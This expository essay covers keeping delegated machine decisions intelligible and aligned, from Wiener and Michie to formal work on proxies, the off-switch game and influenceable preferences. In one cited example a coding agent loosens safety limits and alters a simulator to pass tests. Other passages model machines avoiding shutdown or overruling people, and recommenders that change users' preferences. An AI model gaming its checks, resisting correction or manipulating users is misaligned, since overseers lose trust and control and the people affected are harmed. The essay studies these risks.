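# Keeping delegated AI decisions intelligible and true to human criteria

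## Delegated decisions, explanations and evaluation functions

In the study of automated decisions, delegation means letting a machine make all or most of a decision on someone's behalf. For example, a bank might use a formula to screen loan applications, or a steelworks might let a computer set the speed of its rollers. The person or organization that delegates the decision is called the principal. Principals have criteria, which are the standards they would apply if they were deciding themselves. Some of these criteria are written down, but many become clear only when someone objects to a result.

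The machine's evaluation function is whatever part of it scores or ranks the options. It may be a sum that fits on one line or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Most evaluation functions work through proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the principal cares about. For example, a lender cares whether an applicant will pay next year's instalments. Nobody can measure that today, so the function uses whether the applicant paid last year's.

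When a decision is delegated to a machine, the people concerned may be unable to understand how the machine reaches it, and the machine may score options by standards that are not theirs. The procedure should therefore be intelligible and its explanations explicit, and the evaluation function should stay aligned with the principal's criteria even as the world, the machine and those criteria change.

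### A loan score

Suppose a lender scores every applicant by one rule and accepts anyone who reaches 10:

score = 3 × repayment record + 2 × income stability − 4 × debt

An applicant arrives with a repayment record of 3, income stability of 4 and debt of 2.

| | Applicant's figure | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 3 | +3 | +9 |
| Income stability | 4 | +2 | +8 |
| Debt | 2 | −4 | −8 |
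| Score | | | 9 |

The lender refuses. The rule is intelligible, meaning that the people concerned can follow, predict and dispute it with the time and memory they have. In this case, they need only a pencil to work through it. The table is an explicit explanation because it shows which considerations led to the decision and how. It is also a faithful explanation because it gives the actual reasons for the refusal. A clerk's letter blaming the applicant's unsteady income would have been explicit and plausible but false, since income stability added as many points as debt took away.

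Anyone can check whether an explanation of a sum is faithful by doing the arithmetic, but checking a language model's explanation is much harder. Many language models produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which reads like an explanation whether or not it affected the answer.

The applicant may care less about the table than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. With debt at 1, the score would have been 9 + 8 − 4 = 13, and the lender would have accepted. A repayment record of 4 would also have been enough, with a score of 12, as would income stability of 5, with a score of 11. Some counterfactuals are more useful to the applicant than others, since a person can sometimes clear a debt in a few months but cannot change several years of late payments. Counterfactuals also disclose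 less than the rule does, because an applicant who learns that a debt of 1 would have been enough still does not know how heavily debt weighs.

### Wiener's machine that learns its own weights

The lender wrote those weights and can state them. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) considers what happens when the machine sets the weights. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines. He began by rejecting the popular and comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so people can always step in and change its course.

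Wiener's example was a program for playing checkers or chess. The simplest version assigns numerical weights to factors such as the value of pieces gained or lost and their mobility, adds them up for each legal move, and plays the move with the highest total. The loan score is also a weighted sum. An opponent soon finds such play rigid. In the next version, the program periodically stops playing and searches its past games for the weighting that best separates wins from losses and draws, then resumes play with the new weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

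The designer still knows the list of factors, which has not changed, but has lost what Wiener called effective understanding, a grasp of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions and of the purpose of many of its moves. This is partly because of how the weights are set. The University of Texas at Austin's *Samuel's Checkers Program* describes a 1959 program that raised or lowered its weights depending on whether it won or lost. Each game produces a single result from dozens of moves, so it is difficult to tell which moves were responsible. The final weights are the combined result of many games, and no individual weight comes with a reason.

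Wiener granted that people can perhaps comprehend any machine they build, sooner or later, but he worried that they would do so too late. Because a machine works faster than its critics, they may come to understand how it did a task only after it has finished, when criticism no longer changes anything. Understanding must therefore develop at the same pace as performance (*pari passu*). An off switch does not remove the difficulty, because the operator still needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

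Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program of 1959, thought Wiener's argument was wrong. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program learned to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine play, starting from an incomplete and partly redundant list of parameters without their signs or weights. But four months after Wiener's article, he replied in the same journal that a machine "is not a genie", and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1981), in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

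Samuel has the stronger argument on whether machines have a will, but Wiener's argument does not need them to have one. The problem lies in the subsidiary intentions. Samuel specified a procedure for finding weights, not the weights themselves, and a person can know such a procedure perfectly without knowing which weights it will find or how the program will play as a result.

Chess programs have since given up the readable list of factors too. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine, announced with version 16.1 that they had removed its handcrafted evaluation and now relied on neural networks alone. The handcrafted evaluation scored positions by chess concepts that experts had written down and tuned, while the networks start from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. According to project documentation quoted in a Lichess forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer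 flow*, the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. At that gap, the stronger side can expect to score about four of every five points, so going back to the experts' concepts would mean losing more games.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener's article contains a second argument, which is easy to miss because he doesn't separate it from the first. He wrote that if a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener offers this as another case of information that comes too late. But the owner may understand completely that the factory makes as many bottles as it can. His mistake was to specify output when he wanted profit, because output was a good proxy for profit only until the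 market was full.

Wiener's starker example is the war game. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the launching of weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change before the machine had enough experience. It would have to learn from a game with rules for victory. If those rules differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation" of it.

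Wiener made the point with fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw; theorems about proxies came later. The fables illustrate two separate faults, understanding the machine too slowly and asking it for the wrong thing. Faster understanding would have helped the owner of the bottle machine stop it sooner, but he still would not have known what to ask for.

### Michie's human window

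Wiener identified time as the limit on understanding. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park and a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, added memory and calculation. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) put the brain's capacities at about eighteen mental discriminations a second and seven items in short-term memory, give or take half. A program that searches ahead through possible moves can print its entire analysis on request, but this may run to a million positions. At one discrimination per position, a reader would need more than fifteen hours to get through it and would have forgotten nearly all of it by the end.

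The opposite kind of program looks up stored moves instead of searching for them. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Working backwards, he computed the best move in each of some four million positions and stored them in a table. With best play, the side with the queen wins from nearly all of these positions, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to win with the queen while the program defended using the table. They failed repeatedly, even though the positions were theoretically won. Players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, but the program repeatedly did so. When the masters wanted to know its strategy, the only answer available, according to Michie and Johnston, was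 "It's in the table."

Both programs are correct, but a person can understand only the first and carry out only the second. Van Emden and Vellino explain this distinction in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A searching program that contains little beyond the rules of chess is human-intelligible, since anyone can check that the rules are right, but no person could carry it out. The table is human-executable, since a child could look up the move in a printed copy without knowing what it was for. Some programs are both, such as one that breaks the ending into stages, each with a goal like driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie called this overlap the human window.

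A program can be hard to understand even when its format is readable. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, described a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, that the computer scientist Ross Quinlan had generated by machine from 715 example positions in another chess ending. The computer took 34 seconds to produce the tree, which ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write by hand. Each test was simple, but the tree had 177 nodes, and a chess master who saw it found it "completely opaque".

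The window also differs from person to person. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, treat intelligibility as a relation between a sender, a message and a particular receiver. They count an explanation as showing signs of intelligibility if the receiver confirms it, refutes it or performs better because of it. The last of these is close to a test Michie later set for learning programs, that they should teach people something. Their example of refutation is a radiologist who read a program's reasons for classing an X-ray as not Covid, which included a low probability of clouding in the lungs. The radiologist objected that the program had missed clouding in the right upper lobe. The explanation was wrong, but it was intelligible enough for a specialist to show where, which most patients could not have done.

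### Why control rooms

Michie and Johnston saw little harm in leaving a program, such as one for scheduling, as a black box if it does its job better than a manager would. But they wrote that decisions should be "not only scrutable but refutable" in systems that people must supervise and may have to overrule, such as air traffic control, nuclear power and missile warning. Ireson-Paine (2024), in *The Importance of Explainability*, quotes a 1982 sentence of Michie's against letting such control rooms become "polluted with uncomprehended descriptions". If a warning system reports that twenty missiles are on their way, an officer has to be able to find out the reason for the report before he acts. North American air defence had sent out three false alerts in eight months over 1979 and 1980.

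Their main industrial case was a highly automated mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened in 1975 to roll hot steel into strip. Output fell because the operators did not understand the theory behind the controlling computer, so they stood back, intervened late, and sometimes left the control desks empty. According to Van Emden and Vellino, the operators were at first tempted to interfere while the automatic control was working well, and once they had learned not to, they failed to step in when it was not. They had the authority to accept or reject the computer's output but could not tell which to do. They lacked what is called appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

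The case is only suggestive. The new mill also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators could not see the strip they were rolling, and that alone might have unsettled them. The plants that did better used traditional controls, not automation with a more intelligible computer. Michie and Johnston's other main example, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, is even less relevant. Between 100 and 200 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators lost track of what was happening. This is good evidence that too much correct information can overwhelm people, but an alarm panel does not score options, so the accident provides little evidence about evaluation functions.

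Michie and Johnston wrote that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency", and thought the sacrifice worthwhile because machines were getting cheaper and people were not. They preferred to seek transparency through expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules. Van Emden and Vellino are more hopeful about this trade-off. In the queen-and-rook ending, a program built from human concepts needs far less memory than the table and far less calculation than the full search. It would therefore be the most economical to run on a small enough computer, though they concede that no computer now on sale is that small.

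### One requirement without the other

A machine may serve its principal perfectly even if people cannot follow its workings, or fail to serve its principal even if everyone can.

The lender in the earlier example might want to disregard debts that came from illness. If half of the applicant's debt is a hospital bill, then by the lender's own criteria the debt figure should be 1 and the score 13, and the applicant should get the loan. The machine still gives a score of 9. The table of contributions and the counterfactual are still true, so the explanation is faithful, and the rule is fully intelligible, but the evaluation function is misaligned. Changing the weights would not fix this, because two applicants with the same three figures get the same score under any weights, even if one has a hospital bill and the other a gambling debt. The lender has to add an input that distinguishes them.

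The lender may have always held this view without writing it down, or may have formed it after reading a month of refusal letters. The second case is an example of criteria drift, in which people's standards change over time, sometimes because they have seen the machine's outputs. A function that matched the lender's criteria in January can therefore be misaligned by March, even if nobody has changed the function.

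Thompson's table has the opposite problem. It was designed to delay defeat for as long as possible, which is exactly what a player with the rook wants, and its four million entries did so without a mistake. But two masters who played against it could not make sense of its moves.

Chess is an easy case, however, because the rules fix what counts as winning and Thompson could compute every position. He could therefore trust the table without understanding its moves. A lender has no such grounds for trusting its formula, but it can find the fault by reading it, because the formula has only three terms and none of them covers illness. Suppose the lender had instead used something like a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs. The network might or might not have learned the lender's leniency about hospital bills from past decisions. The lender could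 not find out by reading the network, and would have to infer the answer from who got loans and who did not.

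## Formal results on when to delegate and why a fixed evaluation function fails

Unlike Thompson with his chess table, most principals have only a rough idea of how much information a machine has and how closely its evaluation function matches their criteria. Several groups of researchers have modeled the decision to delegate mathematically. Their theorems follow from their assumptions, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real machines and people satisfy those assumptions.

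### Delegating every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. The principal has beliefs about the world and about what the agent (here, the machine) believes. She picks the option with the highest expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. The agent does the same. In the starting case, the two have the same criteria and differ only in their beliefs.

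In their example, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks the two equally likely. She can take a bet that pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, or a second bet that pays the reverse. Each has an expected payoff of 0 for her. The agent is better informed. If the state is a, it assigns that state a probability of 0.8 and takes the first bet. If the state is b, it assigns that state a probability of 0.9 and takes the second. The agent is never certain, but it always considers the true state more likely, so it wins either way and the principal's expected payoff from delegating is 1.

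Delegating every possible decision takes more. The principal *totally trusts* the agent if learning that its estimate of some quantity X is t or higher would always leave her own estimate at t or higher too:

E[X | the agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a person should expect delegating to an agent to be at least as good as choosing for herself in every decision problem if and only if she totally trusts the agent. She can totally trust it and still think its estimates are too cautious. But if she learns that it estimates a quantity to be at least some number, her own estimate must then be at least that number too. Suppose a lender learns that its machine expects at least 95% of a group of new businesses to repay, but the lender, knowing how the machine tends to err, still expects only 85%. That one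 difference is enough to rule out total trust, so there is some decision the lender should make itself.

The condition becomes stricter when the agent has criteria of its own. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. They prove that delegating every decision is then rational only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. Otherwise, the next decision might be between two acts they would still disagree about.

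### Delegating some decisions

People routinely delegate to others who fail this test. Many investors use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time with them than the patients would like. Herrmann and colleagues explain this by restricting the decisions that can arise.

Suppose the only decision is whether to accept a bet on rain at price x, which pays 1 − x if it rains and −x if it does not. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60% or 40%, but the principal believes the agent is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain when its estimate is 60% and impossible when its estimate is 40%. She should delegate whatever the price. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts exactly when rain is coming. At any other price, it makes the same choice she would have made alone. Yet the two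 can still disagree. At a price of 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when its estimate is 60%, while the principal would accept if she knew that estimate, expecting to gain 0.1.

Delegation was safe only while no decision depended on the point where the principal and agent disagree, and adding one more kind of bet is enough to change that. Suppose the 0.9 bet is now void unless the agent's estimate is 60%. If the principal chose alone, she would accept, because half the time the bet is void and half the time she gains 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.05. The agent, when its estimate is 60%, expects to lose 0.3 and refuses.

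When decisions do affect it, the principal must weigh the agent's better information against its different criteria. In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values the box does not hold before he decides. If he shared her criteria, his choices would earn her an average of 2.33. But Bob's payoff differs from hers by either +4 or −3, so he sometimes opens boxes that she would leave shut if she had his information, and leaves shut boxes that she would open. His choices earn her an average of only 1.92, so she should keep the decision.

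The third factor is *reach*, the range of decisions an agent can access. Suppose Alice can find only three kinds of box, worth 2, 0 and 0 on average to someone who opens only those worth opening. Bob has the same beliefs and criteria but can also find two better kinds, worth 2.5 and 5. If every kind is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she gains from delegating if his fee is below about 1.2. She should delegate even to someone who is trying to harm her if the worst option available to him is better than the best one available to her. Greater reach can also hurt her, since a more capable agent may get into situations with far worse outcomes than any she would have met.

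Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases using a score that subtracts gains from losses, which can mislead. In one example, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice alone would never open it. Bob is wary of large losses, can rule out one value, and charges $50. By this score, Alice should delegate. But Bob's choices earn her only about $23 per box before the fee, so she loses about $27 after it, whereas she would lose nothing by never opening the box. The general argument still holds, because delegating to Bob would be worthwhile at any fee below about $23.

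A principal who faces many small decisions can also learn from experience by delegating some and not others, then comparing the results. This does not help with a one-time decision that matters a great deal.

### Simple models and targeted explanations

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a principal who can see only part of how an agent decides. The principal might be a financial regulator and the agent a lender whose credit-scoring model is too complex for the regulator to understand as a whole. The regulator can ban complex models and allow only a formula with a few variables, which she can read and control completely. Or she can allow a complex model and look at a short explanation of how its scores vary with a few chosen variables. She dictates what that explanation must show, and the lender is free to choose the rest of the model.

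The short formula removes the misalignment but loses the information in the other variables. The lender could keep that information by using a complex model, but would then be free to act as it likes in whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Blattner and colleagues prove that if the regulator and the lender want different predictions, the complex model serves the regulator better exactly when the difference between her ideal model and the lender's is easier to explain than her ideal model itself.

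For example, suppose creditworthiness depends on ten unrelated factors measured on the same scale. The regulator wants a weight of 2 on nine of them. The tenth is a credit line secured on the applicant's home, and she wants a weight of −3 on it because she thinks it is dangerous in a recession. The lender agrees about the nine but gives the tenth a weight of 0. A formula or an explanation can cover only two factors. The regulator's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the weights she wants and the weights in use.

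| Rule | Remaining differences | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with two factors, including the tenth | Eight factors missing, each wanted at 2 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Complex model, explained by two of the nine agreed factors | The tenth factor, by 3 | 9 |
| Complex model, explained by two factors including the tenth | None | 0 |

An explanation designed to describe as much of the lender's model as possible would pick two of the nine agreed factors, because the tenth has no effect on the lender's scores. Blattner and colleagues call this an *agnostic explainer* and point out that many existing explanation tools work this way. A *targeted explainer* instead focuses on the variables over which the two parties are likely to disagree. It describes less of the model but gives the regulator more control over what she cares about.

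The short formula has the lower loss when the disagreement covers many factors. If the lender's weights were wrong by 3 on all ten factors, a two-factor explanation would correct two of them and leave a loss of 8 × 9 = 72, compared with 32 for the formula.

Sometimes the parties agree about each individual case but care about different populations. For example, a hospital may buy a screening model from a vendor who tuned it on other patients. With a flexible model and plenty of data, this causes no conflict, because the best prediction for a given patient is the same for both parties. Requiring a simple model creates a conflict, because improving its accuracy on some patients means reducing it on others.

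Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on US credit records. They built a credit score using more than 500 variables and data on over 200,000 borrowers, and simulated a regulator who wanted similar approval rates across groups. Without constraints, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. An agnostic explainer cut the gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one cut it to nearly zero, while the score still predicted risk well. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

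This is good evidence against assuming that the most readable model is also the fairest. But the researchers chose the regulator's preferences themselves, so they knew what the explainer should target. A real principal may not know where her criteria differ from the machine's. The lender who never thought of hospital bills could have found the omission by reading a three-term formula, but would not have asked for an explanation targeted at illness.

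### When the function omits something

That formula would have wrongly refused some applicants but done no further damage, because a loan formula does not search for new ways to raise the scores it gives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study machines that keep raising their own score.

Suppose a machine divides 10 units of spending between two goods, a and b. The principal values the result at √a + √b, so each additional unit of a good is worth less to her than the last. The proxy counts only √a.

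| Units of a | Units of b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A machine that maximizes the proxy puts everything into a and achieves a true value of 3.16, when 4.47 was possible. If it starts from 1 unit of a, the true value rises along with the proxy for the next four units, so anyone who checked then would think the proxy was well chosen. The last unit raises the proxy by 0.16 but lowers the true value by 0.84.

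The loss ends there only because b cannot fall below zero. In the general model, the world has L attributes, all of which the principal values, and the proxy refers to fewer than L of them. The machine raises the proxy as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the principal then ends up below any level of value one cares to name, however low, under these conditions:

- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering others.
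- For any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set (mathematicians call it compact). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it hits a floor.

The second condition holds, for instance, when the attributes contribute separately to the principal's value and to the use of resources, and her gain from spending another unit of resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as she gets more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the condition fails, they can construct a proxy that omits at least one attribute, and a path along which the machine maximizes that proxy while the true value keeps returning above a certain level.

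The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, the true value eventually falls below its starting point.

The theorem describes the end state of optimization, so it doesn't show that a machine does any harm if it stops early. It also doesn't specify how much optimization is too much, though later experiments have measured this on trained reward models.

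### Could a designer leave nothing out?

Writing better objectives is unlikely to solve the problem completely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to employment contracts, which rarely cover every contingency because doing so would be impossible or too expensive. Some gaps are drafting errors, but many would remain however careful the drafter was. By analogy, researchers should assume when designing machines that the stated reward will differ from what people want.

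In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much a designer would have to specify. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every trick in advance.

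Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information, in bits, that the designer must supply about her true preferences. In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the minimum is roughly:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ chance that a given outcome is attainable) × (bits needed to pick out a safe outcome reliably enough)

The first factor is needed because any one safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. The minimum is about 4 million bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe, any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. A designer could easily supply that much, since it is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they treat an outcome as a whole future history, which might take terabytes to specify, and suppose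 that the list needs millions or billions of them.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad would teach the machine nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a version in which the machine generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays very large, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. But lessons still don't carry over from one group to another, and people who teach by example rely on that. The theorem shows that fixed objectives are dangerous when lessons don't carry over in this way, but how much of that danger remains when they do is an open question.

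Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy improves on an uninformed choice if the machine optimizes it only weakly. In the two-goods example, this means stopping near 5 units of a. The theorem guarantees that a safe amount of optimization exists but does not provide a way to find it.

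### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the principal update the machine's objective at regular intervals. Each time, she reviews the state of the world and gives the machine a new proxy made up of the attributes she would currently gain most from increasing.

Starting from 1 unit of a and 9 of b, a further unit of a is worth about three times as much to her as a further unit of b, so she puts a in the proxy. If she reviews the result after every unit the machine moves from b to a, she stops at 5 units of each, where a further unit of either is worth the same and the total value is the highest possible, 4.47. If the machine moves eight units between reviews, it reaches 9 units of a and a value of 4.00, the same as at the start. If it moves nine, the value is 3.16, lower than at the start.

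The guarantee therefore holds only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react. This condition of the theorem matches Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance. The principal must also be able to see what the machine has done to the goods she left out of the proxy. If she watched only the proxy, she would see it rise at every review and would never change it.

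The guarantee also requires the machine to be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted good only when doing so helps the proxy, and uses all the resources this frees. Without this assumption, the machine might destroy most of b for a negligible gain in a, and the principal's safest policy would be to switch it off at once.

Another remedy is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The two remedies can be combined. At each review, the principal names the attributes from which she would gain most and least, and the machine trades one against the other while holding the rest constant. This process converges to the best possible state. In practice, it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

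### The off-switch game

Updating works only if the machine lets the principal intervene. A machine with a fixed objective may do better by preventing intervention, since it cannot achieve its objective once switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the objective can remove this incentive.

Their machine aims to maximize what is good for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide. Suppose that the act is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

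- acting at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows the act's value: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the act when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. They also prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to each case.

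The advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is certain that the act is worth +1, acting and deferring both yield 1, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse. The table shows the results when the human gives the wrong answer at the same fixed rate for good and bad acts.

| Machine's probability that the act is good | Best value without asking | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
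|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (switch off) | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 (act) | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 (act) | 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.997 (act) | 0.999 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 (act) | 1 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the machine's belief about the act's value follows a bell curve:

advantage of deferring = variance of the belief × responsiveness of the human − size of the expected value × chance that the human overrules the machine

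Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes to allow an act as its value rises. It is low for someone who decides almost at random. One example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

Making the machine as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because the machine could not then tell which acts are worth proposing. The resulting loss grows with the number of acts it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

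### Where the argument for deference breaks

Later work has mostly tested the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance first sets the value of the act, which the human then learns but the machine does not. In practice, the machine may know more than the human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side hold information that the other lacks. They find that even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a human who cannot rank the options at all, perhaps because she has several sets of criteria in mind.

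Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a small chance of human error makes acting without asking better than deferring. A machine is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while deferring to Alice has 40.5 if she never errs. But her answer might be misleading because she is unclear, or because she is deceiving the machine or herself. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

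The argument for deference was that asking provides information, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth replies that deferring is different from learning, because a machine that defers must do what Alice says, while one that only learns can hear her refuse and book the hotel anyway. With an error rate of 2%, listening to Alice and then choosing is worth 40, and obeying her is worth slightly less. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that a machine that chooses for itself would still listen to her.

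He also argues that the game replaces the original difficulty with a similar one. Making the machine uncertain about the objective was attractive because nobody can write down the right objective. But once humans can err, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts from, and nobody knows how to write down the right prior either. A machine that starts out confident in a wrong idea of what Alice wants will treat her refusal as a mistake. Neth accepts that a machine with good probabilities is right to overrule a confused person, but he argues that people outside the machine cannot assume its probabilities are good, and that one failure to defer may be irreversible.

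These results concern an idealized machine that calculates expected values. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously corresponds to this calculation, so we cannot use the game to predict whether a particular language model will accept correction. The game shows that deference based on uncertainty weakens as the machine grows more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

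### Criteria that change

In the models so far, the principal has one fixed set of criteria. Updating the proxy corrects a bad description of those criteria, and the off switch lets her enforce them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the criteria are fixed. In their model, a person can be in one of several cognitive states, each with its own way of scoring what the machine does, and the machine's actions can move the person between states. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person might reach.

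In the paper's main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the system judges each step by Bob's criteria at the time, its best policy over three steps is to convert him, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it judges every step by his original criteria, it should never show him such material. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his criteria, judging by those criteria means it should keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind.

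The scores alone don't determine whether to use Bob's preferences from before or after the change. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the same scores would describe a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on how the change came about, which the scores don't include.

They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

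| Criteria used to judge the machine's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's criteria at each moment | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's criteria at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even sooner |
| The person's criteria at the start | Old criteria become locked in, and the person may end up miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine cannot help people improve on that course, and some bad influence still pays |
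| Those at each moment, with any influence on criteria forbidden | Often the machine can do little except nothing |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The machine is less capable, and some quick manipulation still pays |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice |
| Every set the person might come to hold, all of which must accept the result as no worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

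The third row can still serve a person badly, although it looks like the safest because a machine that ignores later criteria seems to have no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A machine that serves his original criteria pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is.

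Changing how far ahead the machine looks does not solve the problem either. A machine that looks only a short way ahead cannot carry out slow manipulation, but it also ignores slow damage. For example, it will favor clickbait if that wins the next click, even if users later lose trust and leave. Looking further ahead corrects this but makes it worthwhile for the machine to spend time changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, a machine that looks far enough ahead and judges each step by the criteria the person holds at that step will always change them.

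Regular updating therefore protects a principal much less against a machine that affects what she will say at the next review than against a bad proxy. Once the system has converted Bob, he will answer any new request for his criteria with the ones it converted him to.

### What permanent alignment can mean

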